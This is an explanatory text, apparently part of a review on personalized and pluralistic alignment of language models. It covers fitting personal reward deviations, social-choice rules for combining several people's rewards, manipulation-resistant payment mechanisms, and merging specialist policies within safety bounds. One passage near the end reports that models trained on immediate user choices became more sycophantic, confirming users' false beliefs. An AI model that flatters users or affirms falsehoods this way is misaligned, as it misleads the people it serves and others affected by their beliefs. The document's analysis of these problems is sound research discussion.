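People who differ from a default must give more evidence of their preferences. Suppose newcomers start from the shared reward in the first example, with a gap of 2.2 in favor of the short answer. The system then fits a personal deviation δ by minimizing the summed loss plus δ²/2. A newcomer who likes short answers needs no comparisons, but one who prefers long answers must choose them five times in a row before the model ranks the long answer first. If the default gap were 0, one choice would be enough.

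New users may also do best to keep the default permanently. Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting personal terms never improved on the population direction for the new users they tested. If that holds more widely, the choice of whose preferences set the default matters more for newcomers than any later personalization.

The population direction depends more on which comparisons are sampled than on the random seed used in training. Directions from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, while those from different splits of the data had a similarity of 0.86, an angle of about 30 degrees. On Community Alignment, the population direction worked as well for new users as for those it was fitted on. But both groups had joined the same study, so the result doesn't show how well the direction suits people outside it.

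### One answer for several people

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone, such as the minutes of a meeting. A regulator might also require a single model for everyone, a case that Park and colleagues consider. They first estimate each person's reward and then combine the rewards for every possible answer:

combined reward = (1/α) · ln( (1/N) · Σ e^(α·r_i) ).

r_i is person i's reward for the answer, and N is the number of people. At α = 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average. It approaches the worst-off person's reward as α falls toward minus infinity and the best-off person's reward as α rises toward infinity.

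Park and colleagues justify this family by six conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision:

- If one person gains and nobody loses, the result is better.
- It doesn't matter which person gets which reward.
- Small changes in rewards don't cause sudden jumps in the combined reward.
- People who are equally well off under two answers don't affect the choice between them.
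- Adding the same amount to everyone's rewards changes no ranking.
- Moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement.

They state that only this family satisfies all six conditions, but the last condition holds only when α is negative. At α = 1, two people with rewards of 0 and 2 have a combined reward of 1.43, compared with 1 if each gets 1. Averaging gives 1 in both cases. The conditions therefore support giving priority to the worse-off but don't determine how much.

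Suppose three colleagues must share one set of minutes. A and B attended the meeting and prefer short minutes, but C missed it and learns nothing from short ones.

| Minutes | A | B | C | Sum | Average | α = −1 | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2.67 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Detailed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sum favors short minutes, while the worst-off rule favors detailed ones. The result changes at α of about −0.35. Comparison data cannot show which side of that value is right, because that choice is a judgment about fairness.

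The experiments don't help with this judgment either. Park and colleagues tried five values of α, but they combined rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries rather than the preferences of three people. They published example summaries but didn't ask anyone which rule was fairer.

### Rewards without a common scale

Adding rewards assumes that one point means the same for everyone, but pairwise choices don't establish this. The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two rewards from how consistently a person chooses. Suppose C cares three times as much about the minutes but also answers three times as erratically. C's choices would look the same, and the fitted rewards would still be 0 and 2. If the rewards reflected how much C cares, they would be 0 and 6, and detailed minutes would have the higher total, 10 to 8.

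The worst-off rule also depends on where each person's zero lies, which choices don't determine. Adding 5 to both of C's rewards changes none of C's predicted choices, but it raises those rewards to 5 and 7. The worst-off person now gets 4 from short minutes and 2 from detailed ones, so the rule switches to short minutes. The sum is still higher for short minutes, by 13 to 11. Only the average is unaffected by such shifts, so every other rule in the family needs a way to compare how well off different people are.

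This gap also affects the theory. Park and colleagues bound how far a policy trained on the combined reward can fall short of the best one. The proof assumes that a small error in the difference between two rewards causes only a small error in the difference between their exponentials. But rewards of 1 and 0 differ by the same amount as rewards of 2 and 1, while at α = 1 their exponentials differ by 1.7 and 4.7. As written, the proof therefore covers only the average.

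Nash's bargaining rule is an alternative that needs no common scale. The rule, which Park and colleagues discuss in connection with a 2024 paper by Zhong and colleagues, subtracts each person's lowest reward and multiplies the results across people. Changing one person's units multiplies every product by the same number, and changing their zero has no effect. In the example, a policy that writes short minutes with probability p gives A and B an average gain of 2p each and C a gain of 2(1 − p). The product is largest at p = 2/3, so the group gets short minutes two-thirds of the time. However, adding an answer that C detests lowers C's minimum and can therefore change the result, even if nobody would choose that answer.

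Averaging rewards is also difficult in practice when their scales differ. Jang and colleagues trained a policy on the average of three rewards and got better results when one reward model scored all three preferences than when each preference had its own model. They suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale.

### Exaggeration and its price

People who know how a system combines their preferences may exaggerate them. Someone who prefers short answers 60 percent of the time can choose them every time. The fitted gap then rises from 0.41 to a value limited only by the penalty, and the average shifts in that person's favor.

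Park and colleagues study feedback in which people assign probabilities to answers instead of choosing one. In their example, one person gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The worst-off rule takes the lowest probability anyone gave each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales these to sum to 1, giving 1/3 and 2/3. If the first person instead reports 0.87 and 0.13, the lowest values become 0.2 and 0.13, which rescale to about 0.6 and 0.4, the person's true opinion.

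This works no matter how many other people there are. If the system averaged the reports of 100 people, the same person could raise the first answer's probability only from 20.4 to 20.8 percent. Protecting the worst-off person gives a single dissenter a lot of power, whether or not the dissenter is honest.

The proposed remedy is to charge people for their influence, using a method from auction theory called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism:

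1. Everyone reports an opinion.
2. The system picks the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports.
3. Each person pays the amount by which their report increased the total distance for everyone else.

Suppose A and B want the first answer to have a probability of 0.2 and C wants 0.8. If distance is the squared difference, the result is the average, 0.4. C's distance from it is 0.16, and C pays 0.08 for moving it away from what A and B want. If C reported 1.0 instead, the distance would fall to 0.11, but the payment would rise to 0.14, raising the total from 0.24 to 0.25. C does best by reporting honestly because the payment makes C account for the result's effect on the whole group. Park and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the others report.

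People who report honestly don't all pay the same amount, though. In this example C, who has the unusual taste, pays 0.08, four times the 0.02 that A and B each pay. People can also gain by coordinating. If two people want 0.2 and two want 0.8, the two who want 0.8 can both report 1.0 and reduce their total loss from 0.12 to 0.09 each.

The mechanism also brings back the problem of a common scale, since it assumes everyone makes the same trade-off between money and distance from their preferred result. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that AI companies could build them into annotators' pay. They didn't test the mechanism on people.

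### Letting people choose, within limits

The two papers that introduced merging for language models argue that people should choose their own trade-offs. Rame and colleagues say that training one policy on a fixed mixture of rewards forces engineers to settle the trade-offs before they know what users want. Choosing the merge coefficients after training makes the trade-off visible and lets users change it when their tastes change. Rame and colleagues also quote Kirk and colleagues (2023) on the "tyranny of the crowdworker", meaning that a small number of annotators, mostly in the United States, shape models that everyone uses.

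Jang and colleagues add that declared preferences let users decide which personal information to reveal. They also see merging as fairer to people with rare tastes. They have a point, because a new specialist doesn't need one of the few places in a small basis. But someone still has to decide that the taste deserves a specialist and pay to train it. In their experiment, the researchers wrote all six original preferences, so users could choose only from that list.

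One argument for limits that apply to every user is that people's own choices can cause harm. Rame and colleagues repeat Kirk and colleagues' warning that personalization could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see, and add that this may polarize public debate. In PRISM-X, models trained on people's immediate choices also became more sycophantic. Unlike a preference for short answers, which mainly affects the reader, a preference for answers that confirm a false belief about vaccines can affect other people.

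Rame and colleagues therefore support what Kirk and colleagues call "personalization within bounds". They suggest that specialists trained on diverse, carefully inspected rewards could set these bounds. Users could mix the specialists freely but couldn't add others. If every specialist scored at least 0.8 on a safety test and linear mode connectivity held for that score, every merger with non-negative coefficients would also score at least 0.8.

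That guarantee is only as reliable as the connectivity assumption. In Shi and colleagues' test, an equal-weight merger of three specialists scored lower on harmlessness than the specialists' average. Negative coefficients take the merged policy outside the inspected region. Developers would therefore have to test the mergers as well as the specialists and restrict the coefficients that users can set.

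Developers often use language models to judge whether an answer is within the limits. Bose and colleagues warn that such evaluators usually learn a single ranking for everyone, which undervalues minority preferences. An evaluator like this could treat a harmless but unusual taste as a violation. Including people who have that taste among the judges would help catch such mistakes.
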